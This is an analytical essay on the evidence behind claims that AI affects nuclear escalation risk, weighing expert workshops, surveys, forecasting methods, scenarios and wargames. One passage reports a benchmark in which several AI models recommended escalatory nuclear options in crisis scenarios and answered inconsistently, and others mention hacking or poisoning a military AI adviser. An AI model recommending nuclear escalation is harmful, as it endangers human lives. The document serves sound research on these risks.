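# How claims about AI and nuclear escalation are supported: expert judgement, scenarios, wargames and history

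## What AI is said to do to nuclear risk, and why nobody can observe it

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each needs a way to detect an attack and a way to get orders to its forces. The systems that do this are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, and parts of them have been automated since the 1960s. Armed forces now also use artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many people have written about whether this makes nuclear war more likely, and most of them are worried.

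Escalation is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict, and nuclear escalation is a step towards or across the use of nuclear weapons. A government may escalate on purpose, to win or to frighten its opponent, but writers on AI worry more about wars that nobody chose. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, adopts a definition from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, under which a step counts as escalation if at least one side thinks it crosses a significant threshold. The two sides may disagree about where the thresholds are, so a state can cause inadvertent escalation by deliberately doing something it thinks is harmless but its opponent sees as a large step towards war.

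Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that is sure of its second strike can wait to see whether a warning is real, but one that is unsure has a reason to fire first. Many of the arguments about AI concern whether it strengthens that reason.

### How AI could raise the risk

Decision time is the time leaders have, or believe they have, between a warning and the last moment to respond. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI could shorten this time even if only conventional forces use it. If AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear use. They might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land, or give field commanders advance permission to fire.

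Errors in early warning are a more technical worry. A program that recognises missile launches has to learn from examples, and since there is no data from real nuclear missile attacks, developers would have to train it on simulated ones. It may then fail on something the simulation left out, and an adversary might hack or deceive it. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged a computer's warning of an American attack to be false. A military that trusted its software completely might not keep an officer on watch to question such a warning.

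People overseeing an AI system might also come to accept its output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, extends this worry to presidents, who could have to choose quickly from a list of responses that an algorithm drew up. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, and the speech lists dangers without weighing them against benefits.

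AI is also said to raise nuclear risk by making states fear for the survival of their nuclear forces. States hide part of their arsenal on mobile launchers and submarines so that it will survive an attack. Drones could watch the launchers, sensors could watch the narrow seas that submarines pass through (the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain are the usual example), and software could combine the data fast enough to track both. A state that believes this is happening loses confidence in its second strike and may feel pressure to shoot first in a crisis, even if the tracking does not work.

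A catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party sets off, deliberately or not. Johnson gives the example of a cyber operation against a state's NC3 in which the attacker poses as someone else. The victim mistakes the operation for the prelude to a rival's first strike and responds to the rival. Autonomous weapons would make such mistakes easier to make, because when a drone attacks without a crew, and perhaps without a specific order, the victim has to guess who intended what. Kimball describes a similar confusion when a state runs its nuclear and conventional forces through the same command systems, as the Pentagon plans to do. An attack on the conventional forces can then look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal.

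### How AI could lower it

The same technology could improve warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect when odd readings come from a broken sensor. Detecting broken equipment would be valuable because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

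Horowitz counters the fear of machine-speed war by noting that faster recognition of a launch would also give decision-makers more time. Horowitz also doubts that AI will soon expose hidden forces. To destroy mobile launchers, an attacker would have to track them all at once across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and wait for the weapons to arrive, and by then the launchers would have moved. Watching the oceans would take a very large number of sensors, and better software would not solve the problem of powering them. Militaries also like to keep control of their most destructive weapons, which makes full automation unattractive to them. Horowitz admits that Russia is a large exception, since it has talked about an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle called Poseidon.

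Better warning might still not make anyone safer. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, borrows an analogy from the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which better brakes do not make the game of chicken safer because the drivers go faster. Leaders with better warning systems might likewise push a crisis harder until it felt as dangerous as before. This is a good argument, but it also implies that the same leaders should ease off if AI makes crises feel more dangerous. Nobody has data on which of the two happens. Horowitz raises the possibility that the risks of AI could also make decision-makers more cautious about the technology itself when they choose between algorithms and humans for tasks such as early warning.

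### What states do with AI in 2026, and what they have promised

Accounts of how far AI has entered nuclear operations conflict. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the subject was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said work continues on some nuclear uses, including cybersecurity for NC3. But in March the head of US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, had told Congress that AI was now integral to the command's mission, in testimony that Kimball quotes. In September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described AI as already moving into work that supports nuclear forces, such as intelligence analysis and targeting.

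Much of this disagreement is about what counts as part of the nuclear system. Scharre and Depp list intelligence analysis among the things the Pentagon is doing instead of nuclear AI, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative counts it as part of the nuclear enterprise. The wider definition is more useful for judging risk, because a bad intelligence summary can mislead a president whether or not the software that produced it belongs to NC3.

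Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have made some public statement on human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (last reviewed in July 2026). The statements differ in scope. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which could generously be read to include early warning. The joint statement by the American and Chinese presidents in November 2024 covers only the decision to use the weapons. India's February 2026 statement also referred to decisions. Russia told this year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role. Pakistan has said that it supports the principle and wants all nuclear-weapon states to endorse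 it.

The common slogan "a human in the loop" means, in US usage, that a weapon can engage only targets that a person has selected and authorised. A human "on the loop" can stop the machine but does not have to approve its actions. States have not agreed on what these terms mean for nuclear operations, and the Arms Control Association finds no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also reports that definitions and national positions are vague.

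No nuclear-armed state voted for a UN General Assembly resolution in late 2025 that called for human control and oversight of NC3 systems that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among those against, and China, India and Pakistan among those abstaining. The latest understanding is looser. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This is Bessent's account of the meeting, and it concerns military action in general.

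Even if every state kept its word, the pledges would mainly rule out a machine that fires nuclear weapons on its own. In most of the routes described above, a person makes the final decision after the software has made an error or a rival's drones have raised doubts about whether the submarines could survive an attack.

### Why direct evidence is missing

Johnson (2024) writes that the record is thin because no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 and nobody has seen an AI-enabled war between nuclear powers. India and Pakistan fought the next year, and Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that India attacked infrastructure connected with nuclear weapons. The remark comes in a passage about AI-enabled targeting, but Kimball does not describe what AI did, so the conflict is only a possible exception.

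We would learn very little from one such war anyway, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose the chance of nuclear use is the same every year, *p*. The probability of 81 years without nuclear use is then (1 − *p*)^81, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 3.6 per cent. The record since 1945 is therefore compatible with any annual risk from close to zero to more than 3 per cent. If AI doubled the risk from 0.5 to 1 per cent a year, the average wait for nuclear use would fall from 200 years to 100, and nobody could detect that change from the record.

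Secrecy prevents the next best test, comparing nuclear forces that use more AI with forces that use less, because researchers would have to know which were which. SIPRI (2026) found official postures so unclear that it had to rely on other reports to compare AI's role in three states' nuclear and related systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks that governments themselves have only a limited understanding of the risks.

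Even with full disclosure, if a crisis involving AI ended in nuclear use, nobody could rerun it without the AI to see whether the outcome would differ. Horowitz concludes that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how algorithms will affect nuclear stability. Scholars rely on older crises instead, but Johnson notes that qualitative studies of these draw heavily on two pairs of rivals: the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan.

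### Five claims inside one sentence

Because the evidence is only indirect, a reader has to ask exactly what it is supposed to support. The sentence "AI that shortens decision time makes nuclear war more likely" can express at least five claims, each harder to support than the one before.

The weakest claim is *possibility*, meaning that there is some coherent sequence of events in which AI cuts the time leaders have to decide and nuclear use follows. This is easy to grant, but it covers only AI that shortens the time, so a person can accept it and still believe that AI lowers the risk overall. Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, confirming the launch takes 8 and passing on the order to retaliate takes 5 (the figures are invented). Leaders have 12 minutes to decide. Software that confirms the launch in 4 minutes gives them 16. If instead a rival's AI helps it destroy their command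 posts 10 minutes sooner, they have 2.

The next claim is about *behaviour*, that people would act as the route requires. Leaders with 2 minutes must choose to fire, or must already have given the authority to someone who does. They might instead do nothing. If their second strike is secure, they can retaliate later, and they may think a warning they have no time to check is a poor reason to start a nuclear war.

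*Comparison* is the claim most people hear in the sentence. It holds that nuclear use is more probable in a crisis with AI than in the same crisis without it:

P(nuclear use | crisis, AI) > P(nuclear use | same crisis, no AI)

The claim that AI raises nuclear risk compares the same crisis with and without AI. A wargame in which players with AI use nuclear weapons doesn't support that claim unless other players have faced the same situation without AI. Real states are even harder to compare, because those that automate most may be the ones that already fear losing their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, as Horowitz expects. Such states would be more dangerous even without AI.

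*Size* is how much more probable AI makes nuclear war in a crisis. Doubling the probability adds one nuclear war per 10,000 crises if it starts at 1 in 10,000, but 200 if it starts at 1 in 50. Anyone who reports a ratio without the starting probability leaves out the information a policymaker most needs.

The strongest claim is an *absolute probability*, such as the chance of nuclear use in a given year. Estimating it also requires knowing how often crises happen. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a serious crisis each year and a 1 per cent chance that such a crisis ends in nuclear use. The yearly risk is then 0.05 per cent. If AI doubled the danger within a crisis, the yearly risk would rise to 0.1 per cent. If AI also made governments cautious enough to halve the number of crises, it would return to 0.05 per cent. So a comparison of crises with and without AI can show that AI makes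 them more dangerous even when the yearly risk is unchanged.

Some methods reach further along this scale than others. In a tabletop exercise, people in assigned roles discuss their responses to a developing scenario. In an experimental wargame, researchers play the same game many times and vary one feature at random. A near miss is an incident that, by someone's account, came close to nuclear use.

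Researchers have also begun to test AI models directly. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) describes a test in which the company and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, some models recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 23 per cent of the time and others about 8 per cent. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave five identical answers for only 43 per cent of prompts on average. These results are useful to anyone considering advice from such a model, but they do not show whether a president would follow it.

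In the table, "opinion" means the method collects what people believe about the claim. "In the game" means the result holds for the players, but applying it to real leaders requires further argument.

| Kind of evidence | Possibility | Behaviour | Comparison | Size | Absolute probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert workshops and surveys | Yes | Opinion | Opinion | Opinion | Opinion |
| Numerical forecasts | Little | Opinion | Opinion, if forecasters answer with and without AI | Opinion | Opinion, in a form open to scoring |
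| Written scenarios | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Tabletop exercises and single wargames | Yes | Hints | No | No | No |
| Experimental wargames | Yes | In the game | In the game | In the game, roughly | No |
| Survey experiments | Partly | Stated choices | For one step of the route | For one step of the route | No |
| Past crises | Yes, by analogy | Yes, for real leaders without AI | Weak | No | Rough guide to how often crises occur |
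| Near misses | Yes | A few cases | No | No | Weak |
| Tests of AI models' answers | Yes, for the model's part | Models only | No | No | No |

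## Judging expert workshops and surveys

Expert opinion is the easiest evidence to gather about a war that has never happened. Expert elicitation means collecting specialists' judgements as data, by methods ranging from open discussion to scored probabilities. Most elicitation on AI and nuclear risk is informal. An institute picks a question, invites people from its own network and perhaps sends them something to read. The participants spend a day discussing the organisers' prompts. Staff then turn their notes into a report, with phrases such as "participants agreed" or "some participants argued". Usually nobody votes, so a reader can't tell whether "some" means two people or twenty, and the report includes dissent only if its writers choose to mention it.

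The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of this kind. On 10 February 2026 the federation, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists, brought more than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and philanthropy to a roundtable in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, partnered on the roundtable and funded it. Participants received two papers in advance, including one by Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, which argued that the nuclear age offers useful but limited lessons for AI. The report's first finding is that the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons is informative and incomplete. Participants might well have reached this sensible view without Panda's paper, but the finding isn't evidence that they would have, because the discussion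 started from the paper.

The write-up's chapter "What We Heard" also includes a passage on the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the writers admit did not come up at the meeting. They say the roundtable "did not yield a single thesis" about whether AI makes the nuclear domain safer or more dangerous, and that participants do not necessarily endorse the policy options.

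### RAND's workshops and the headline they produced

RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017 on the period up to 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes the participants in unusual detail. The first workshop, in Santa Monica, had 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. Of the 19 in San Francisco, seven identified their field as AI, five as national security, three as both and four as neither. The 15 in Arlington, outside Washington, included officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department.

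Geist and Lohn sort the opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought that even in 2040 AI would be unable to do the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance, such as telling a real missile launcher from a decoy. "Alarmists" thought that AI would expose hidden forces, or at least convince a rival that it could, and some of them would never trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision. "Subversionists" concentrated on how easily an adversary can fool machine learning. Fooling an enemy's tracking software could restore a state's trust in its second strike, but a state that thinks it can fool its enemy's warning software may be tempted to strike first. Geist and Lohn don't say how many experts were in each camp, and their label "Complacents" implies criticism of the first.

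The makeup of each group seems to have affected its conclusions a good deal. In San Francisco, a group dominated by nuclear-security specialists concluded that AI could let states track and target an adversary's retaliatory forces. A second group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one program learns to make fakes that another program can't recognise, and the group expected states to use such fakes to hide their launchers. In Arlington, where few people knew the technique, participants reached no consensus on the issue.

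Geist and Lohn write in their conclusion that participants agreed AI has significant potential to upset nuclear stability by 2040, but earlier they say that participants did not agree on how or why. Some of the reasons contradict one another. One person fears AI because it will find every launcher, and another because it is so easy to fool. Both count as worried, but each thinks the other is wrong about the technology, so the second opinion adds little support to the first.

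The first of the report's two examples, on mobile launchers, rests mainly on an earlier RAND model of sensors, weapon speeds and blast radii. The model quantifies Horowitz's point that launchers can move before a weapon arrives. In the model, destroying one launcher takes three 475-kiloton warheads from submarine missiles with a ten-minute flight time, or five 100-kiloton warheads. It takes only one or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby.

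Distance matters so much because a launcher can move while a weapon is on its way. A launcher that can drive at 30 km/h in any direction (an illustrative speed) may be anywhere within 5 km after ten minutes, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After two minutes the area is about 3 square kilometres. Better software can't change this, so Geist and Lohn suggest that states could agree to keep such weapons away from each other's launchers. This is the strongest part of their report, because a critic can change an assumption and see how the answer changes.

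The second example is an AI adviser with no connection to the launchers. Geist and Lohn reason that by 2040 AI might play parts of military wargames better than people do, and that commanders would then treat its suggestions as at least equal to a human adviser's. An enemy could hack the adviser, tamper with its training data, feed it misleading inputs, or perhaps find a pattern of launches that the software classifies as harmless. But a well-tested adviser could reduce human error, and a state could share the algorithm with its rival to make miscalculation less likely. Participants disagreed about whether people would ever let a computer influence such decisions. Geist and Lohn thought the split was generational, but call this anecdotal. The example is argued without calculations, so how convincing it is depends on how plausible a reader finds each step.

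Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* then brought the report to a wider audience. Some of the doubt disappeared at each step from the discussion to this headline. The article mentioned that decision aids might help commanders and that arms control might limit the threat to launchers, but it left out the three camps and the disagreement between groups. It opens by citing RAND's experts for the claim that AI is "inching the world closer to catastrophe", and ends by suggesting that fake news combined with AI might bring about a third world war.

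### Wider invitations and counted answers

*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), by Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI, drew on regional workshops in Europe, East Asia and South Asia, so it included the views of specialists whom a meeting in California would mostly miss. A 2025 SIPRI paper by Chernavskikh and Palayer examines how military AI outside the nuclear forces could contribute to nuclear escalation. Work like this is good at finding routes to escalation that American experts overlook, but its claims about those routes are still reasoned opinion.

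A survey at least shows how many experts hold a view. Onderco and Zutt's 2021 paper, *Emerging technology and nuclear security*, drew on a survey of 85 experts and interviews with 14 decision-makers. It concluded that emerging technologies destabilise nuclear deterrence by raising nuclear risk, but can also open opportunities for disarmament. *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security*, an account from the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP, describes their October 2020 presentation of what appears to be the same survey, which covered AI, cyber capabilities and hypersonic weapons. The vast majority of respondents called all three destabilising, but they ranked hypersonic weapons, not AI, as the most disruptive.

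The Vienna account gives the number of experts as 427. Neither account explains the difference. If 427 was the number invited, one in five replied, but that is a guess. In a later paper inspired by the study, Jaeck notes that the experts came mostly from the West.

The newest survey discloses much more about its method. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers that the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, collected between April and July 2026. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, offered $150 and received 111 completed questionnaires. All the respondents were based in the United States, and 87 per cent had worked for its government. Forty-two of them answered an optional section on nuclear weapons.

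Half of those 42 respondents thought the risks of putting current or near-term AI into NC3 outweighed the benefits, 21 per cent took a positive view and 29 per cent were neutral or mixed. If they were a random sample of a larger group, the margin of error on the 50 per cent would be about 15 points either way, but they chose to answer, so the true uncertainty is larger. Another figure of 76 per cent includes everyone who expected AI to affect deterrence or strategic stability, whether for better or worse. Of all the survey's respondents, 54 per cent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 per cent expected it to reduce that risk. This is the survey's most direct evidence of what these experts believe about escalation, but it concerns escalation in general.

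### How agreement misleads

People who think AI is irrelevant to nuclear war rarely attend workshops on the subject. Geist and Lohn admit that their AI participants were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so the "complacent" view may be underrepresented. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think their survey sample probably has too many people who see AI as an important policy issue. Inviting more people from the same network reproduces this bias with a smaller margin of error, so the sample size does not protect against it, although the survey's foreword, by two other writers, presents it as a protection. A panel can also be biased in the other direction, since officers who have spent their careers keeping nuclear forces under tight control might be too confident that the control will last.

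Organisers influence experts' answers before the discussion starts. RAND's first workshop began with four scenarios: a Russian lead in strategic arms, a much larger Chinese arsenal, successful limited nuclear use by Pakistan, and a regional nuclear war started by a collapsing North Korea. The organisers asked which uses of AI might interest states in these scenarios, and participants thought that applying it would probably be destabilising. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* grew out of a concern among the organisation's own advisers that keeping a human in the loop may not be enough. The study team then interviewed 32 experts about risks and opportunities. Research normally starts this way, but the interviews can't count as an independent discovery of the concern.

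In a workshop, junior people may hesitate to contradict a general or a likely employer. A private questionnaire reduces this pressure, but 16 of the 111 respondents in the 2026 survey answered in interviews. The survey's authors accept that some respondents may have given the answers they thought respectable.

Vague words then hide whatever disagreement remains. Someone who puts the chance at one in five and someone who puts it at one in a million can both accept "AI could lead to nuclear war", so a report can record consensus between people whose estimates differ by a factor of 200,000. More definite wording can hide disagreement too. In 1964 Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, described an estimate that had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the people who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from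 20 to 80 per cent.

Write-ups can also change the claim. In the 2026 survey, 62 per cent of the nuclear respondents put one risk in their top three. The detailed finding describes that risk as erroneous or ambiguous AI-assisted *recommendations*. The summary of the same section describes it as erroneous or ambiguous AI-assisted strategic *warning*, and reports that many ranked it as the biggest risk. A false missile warning and bad advice about a real crisis could lead to war in different ways, and they have different remedies.

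Finally, reports cite one another. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites five works when it introduces the danger of automation bias. One is the RAND workshop report, and Horowitz or Paul Scharre co-wrote three of the other four. This is ordinary scholarly practice, and some of the works may contain good evidence, but they are not five independent confirmations. The Future of Life Institute also supported both the 2026 roundtable and the 2026 survey. Inkstick's *When Emerging Technology and Nuclear Weapons Collide* describes a feedback loop in which alarming literature and cautious experts reinforce each other. Such a loop would preserve an underestimate of the risk as well as an overestimate, so finding one does not show that the risk is small.

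### How 85 experts can count as three

Suppose each expert estimates the same quantity, and each estimate is the truth plus an error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of *n* estimates has variance σ²/*n*, so more experts means a better answer. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, because the experts read the same papers and trained in the same places, the variance of the average is

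σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

A group of independent experts would match that accuracy with only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

members. For 85 experts and *r* = 0.3, this is 85 / 26.2, or about 3.2. However many people the organisers add, the number never passes 1/*r*, which here is 3.3.

| Experts asked | Worth, if *r* = 0 | Worth, if *r* = 0.1 | Worth, if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
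| 42 | 42 | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| 85 | 85 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 427 | 427 | 9.8 | 3.3 |

On these assumptions, it hardly matters whether Onderco and Zutt surveyed 85 people or 427. Ten experts from backgrounds different enough to bring *r* down to 0.05 would be worth 6.9 independent experts, about twice as many as either survey group. The value 0.3 is only an illustration, because measuring *r* requires comparing experts' estimates with true answers, and there are none for AI and nuclear war. The formula also assumes that all the experts are equally accurate and all the pairs equally correlated. Even without these assumptions, averaging removes the errors that people make separately and leaves the ones they share.

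### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

Better procedures exist. One began in the early 1950s, when Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer at RAND asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. The experts never met. They answered questionnaires, received information and anonymous reasoning from the organisers, and answered again. The first estimates ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. After five rounds, the highest estimate was about twice the lowest.

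This became the Delphi method. In its usual form:

1. Each expert answers in private and gives reasons.
2. A facilitator circulates the spread of answers and the reasons without names.
3. Everyone may revise, and the facilitator repeats the cycle, often two or three times.
4. The organisers report the middle answer together with the spread that remains.

Anonymity stops people from deferring to rank, but they can still drift towards the middle because it looks safe. Their answers then agree more without being more accurate. Nobody learned whether the seven experts at RAND had converged on the right number of bombs. *Emergence and Convergence* (Bajema, 2018) used a Delphi survey to study emerging technologies and weapons of mass destruction, so the method can be used in this field.

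The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is meant to keep the benefits of conversation. Each expert first researches the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The group then sees everyone's anonymous answers and discusses them with a facilitator, who asks what evidence supports the extreme answers and whether everyone understood the question the same way. The experts don't have to agree. Each makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. For a question such as "will AI shorten decision time?", the discussion would probably reveal that some experts were thinking of early-warning software and others of a rival's drones.

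Neither procedure finds out who is any good. Roger Cooke's classical model does, by giving the experts a test. Alongside the real questions, they answer perhaps ten others whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each unknown quantity an expert gives three numbers: a low one with a 5 per cent chance that the truth lies below it, a middle one that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one with a 5 per cent chance that the truth lies above it. These create four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth lands in them in the proportions *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) over many questions. If it lands in the proportions *s* instead, the mismatch is

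I(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

With *N* test questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*N* × I(*s*, *p*). Roughly, it is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

In an example with ten test questions, the true answer falls once in expert A's lowest bin, four times in each middle bin and once in the highest, which gives A a calibration score of 0.83. Expert B's counts are 2, 3, 2 and 3, so half the answers fall outside ranges that should have contained nine in ten, and B's calibration score is about 0.014. To weight each expert, the model multiplies calibration by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, and it can drop anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off. Seniority and a confident manner don't affect the weight. If A and B gave equally narrow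 ranges and neither was dropped, A would count about 60 times as much as B.

### Why test questions are hard to find

A good question for testing experts' judgement about nuclear escalation draws on the same knowledge and has an answer they can't look up or remember. Nuclear weapons have never been used in a crisis involving AI, so any test has to ask about something else. Questions about Cold War false alarms have answers, but specialists know the famous cases, governments keep others secret, and the officers involved had no modern AI. Questions about the coming year, such as how many missiles North Korea will test, can soon be checked. But skill at predicting routine events may not carry over to predicting what a president with ten minutes to decide would do. The Carnegie Endowment's forecasting workshops have the same problem.

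Organisers could also ask experts to predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them, such as how often a program will mistake a decoy for a launcher, or what share of wargame players will follow an AI's advice. A mixture of such questions would at least identify people who are overconfident about everything, but it would not show that the best scorers understand nuclear escalation.

Ordinary practice is far from this, as the 2026 survey shows. It asked respondents for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their forecasts of when very advanced AI would arrive, which is nearly the format required for Cooke's model. But its main nuclear findings come from ratings, rankings and lists of preferred policies, which no future event could prove wrong.

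### What a workshop can establish

Correlated errors do less damage to a list of possible routes to war than to an averaged estimate, because one participant with a good idea is enough to add a route. The list may still have gaps, since people with the same background can all miss the same thing. The Washington roundtable divided nuclear uses of AI into eight functions: research, monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and force direction. Participants thought AI in research might carry less risk, while AI that supports decisions could carry extreme risks. A study of "AI in NC3" is hard to interpret if it does not say which of these functions it means.

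Workshops also reveal the reasons behind a disagreement, which are often more useful than a count of who holds each view. RAND's Complacents and Alarmists differed partly over whether software can tell launchers from decoys, which engineers could test with real images and decoys. The participants who could not imagine a commander taking a computer's advice about nuclear war disagreed with the others about how people behave, which researchers can study by observing how people respond to such a computer.

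## Judging numerical forecasts of nuclear escalation

A probability removes the vagueness that Sherman Kent found in the phrase "serious possibility". *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives another example of such vagueness. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a 30 per cent chance of success. They told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", and Kennedy reportedly took the odds to be good.

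A number lets other people check a forecast later if the forecaster names an event, sets a deadline and explains how to decide whether the event happened. The claim "AI makes nuclear war more likely" meets none of these conditions. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

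In a 2005 survey for US Senator Richard Lugar, 79 security experts estimated the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and their median answer was 20 per cent. No attack occurred, so the squared error of that forecast is 0.04, while a forecast of 1 per cent would have had a squared error of 0.0001. This doesn't show that 20 per cent was wrong, because even if it was right, there was an 80 per cent chance of no attack. Judging a forecaster requires scoring many forecasts against outcomes, and there are almost no outcomes to use for nuclear war.

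### The Carnegie workshops

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), by Jamie Kwong, Anna Bartoux and James Acton, gives numerical estimates for separate steps of escalation. In 2022, when Russia was making nuclear threats over Ukraine, Acton had publicly doubted efforts to estimate the likelihood of nuclear use. In 2024 the three held one-day workshops on US crises with North Korea (in Washington), Russia (in London) and China (at Stanford). Each workshop had 12 to 14 participants, and 36 people took part in all, including nuclear-policy experts, country specialists, forecasters with strong records and a few psychologists.

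Participants at each workshop read four one-page scenarios set in 2029, each involving 25 deaths. In one of Kwong and colleagues' China scenarios, the United States announces that it will build a storage site for nuclear warheads in Japan, and China responds with a nuclear test. During a later allied air drill, a Chinese missile brings down a Japanese airliner and two fighters collide. In a North Korea scenario, an unarmed missile fired towards Guam hits a community centre.

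From this starting point (threshold 0) a crisis could cross five more thresholds:

1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary uses one against a US state.

"Use" covered any detonation outside a country's own territory, even a test over the open sea. Participants had to estimate the chance of moving from each threshold to the next, and could add probabilities for jumps, such as from an alert straight to an attack on a US state. If nobody adds a jump, the chance of reaching the top is the product of the five steps:

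P(5) = *p*₀₁ × *p*₁₂ × *p*₂₃ × *p*₃₄ × *p*₄₅

In one China scenario, participants' highest and lowest estimates of the probability of reaching threshold 5 were twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) apart. If the crisis happened once a second, all-out nuclear war would occur after 11 seconds on average under the highest estimate, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe under the lowest. Trimming the extremes still left a spread of many orders of magnitude. Kwong and colleagues had hoped to learn whether crises with North Korea were more dangerous than crises with China, but the differences were nowhere near statistically significant. Participants' fields of expertise did not predict their estimates either.

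They argue that this uncertainty comes from escalation itself, not from forecasting. That seems only partly right, because multiplying the chances of successive steps magnifies disagreement. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10 per cent chance gets 1 in 100,000 at the end, while someone who gives each step 1 per cent gets 1 in 10 billion, so a tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold one. Some participants also arrived without understanding conditional probability and struggled with it even after practice. But confusion can't explain all of the uncertainty, since eight forecasters with excellent records also disagreed widely in March 2022. They estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and their highest answer was 4 million times their lowest.

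Participants' estimates also contradicted what they said. In discussion, they stressed how hard it was to foresee the course of a crisis. Yet their estimates implied that, if a crisis did end in an attack on a US state, there was a 70 to 75 per cent chance that it would follow the path each participant thought most likely out of sixteen. Participants also disagreed about which path that was, and the group picked five to eight different ones for each scenario.

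It is unknown whether discussion reduced the disagreement. Participants wrote down estimates, discussed how each threshold might be crossed, and could revise their estimates until they handed them in. The organisers kept the numbers private during this discussion so that participants would not anchor on one another. Participants then saw and discussed the group's results, but did not make the second set of estimates that the IDEA protocol calls for. Discussion helped explain why participants expected different paths, but it did less to explain why their overall probabilities were so far apart.

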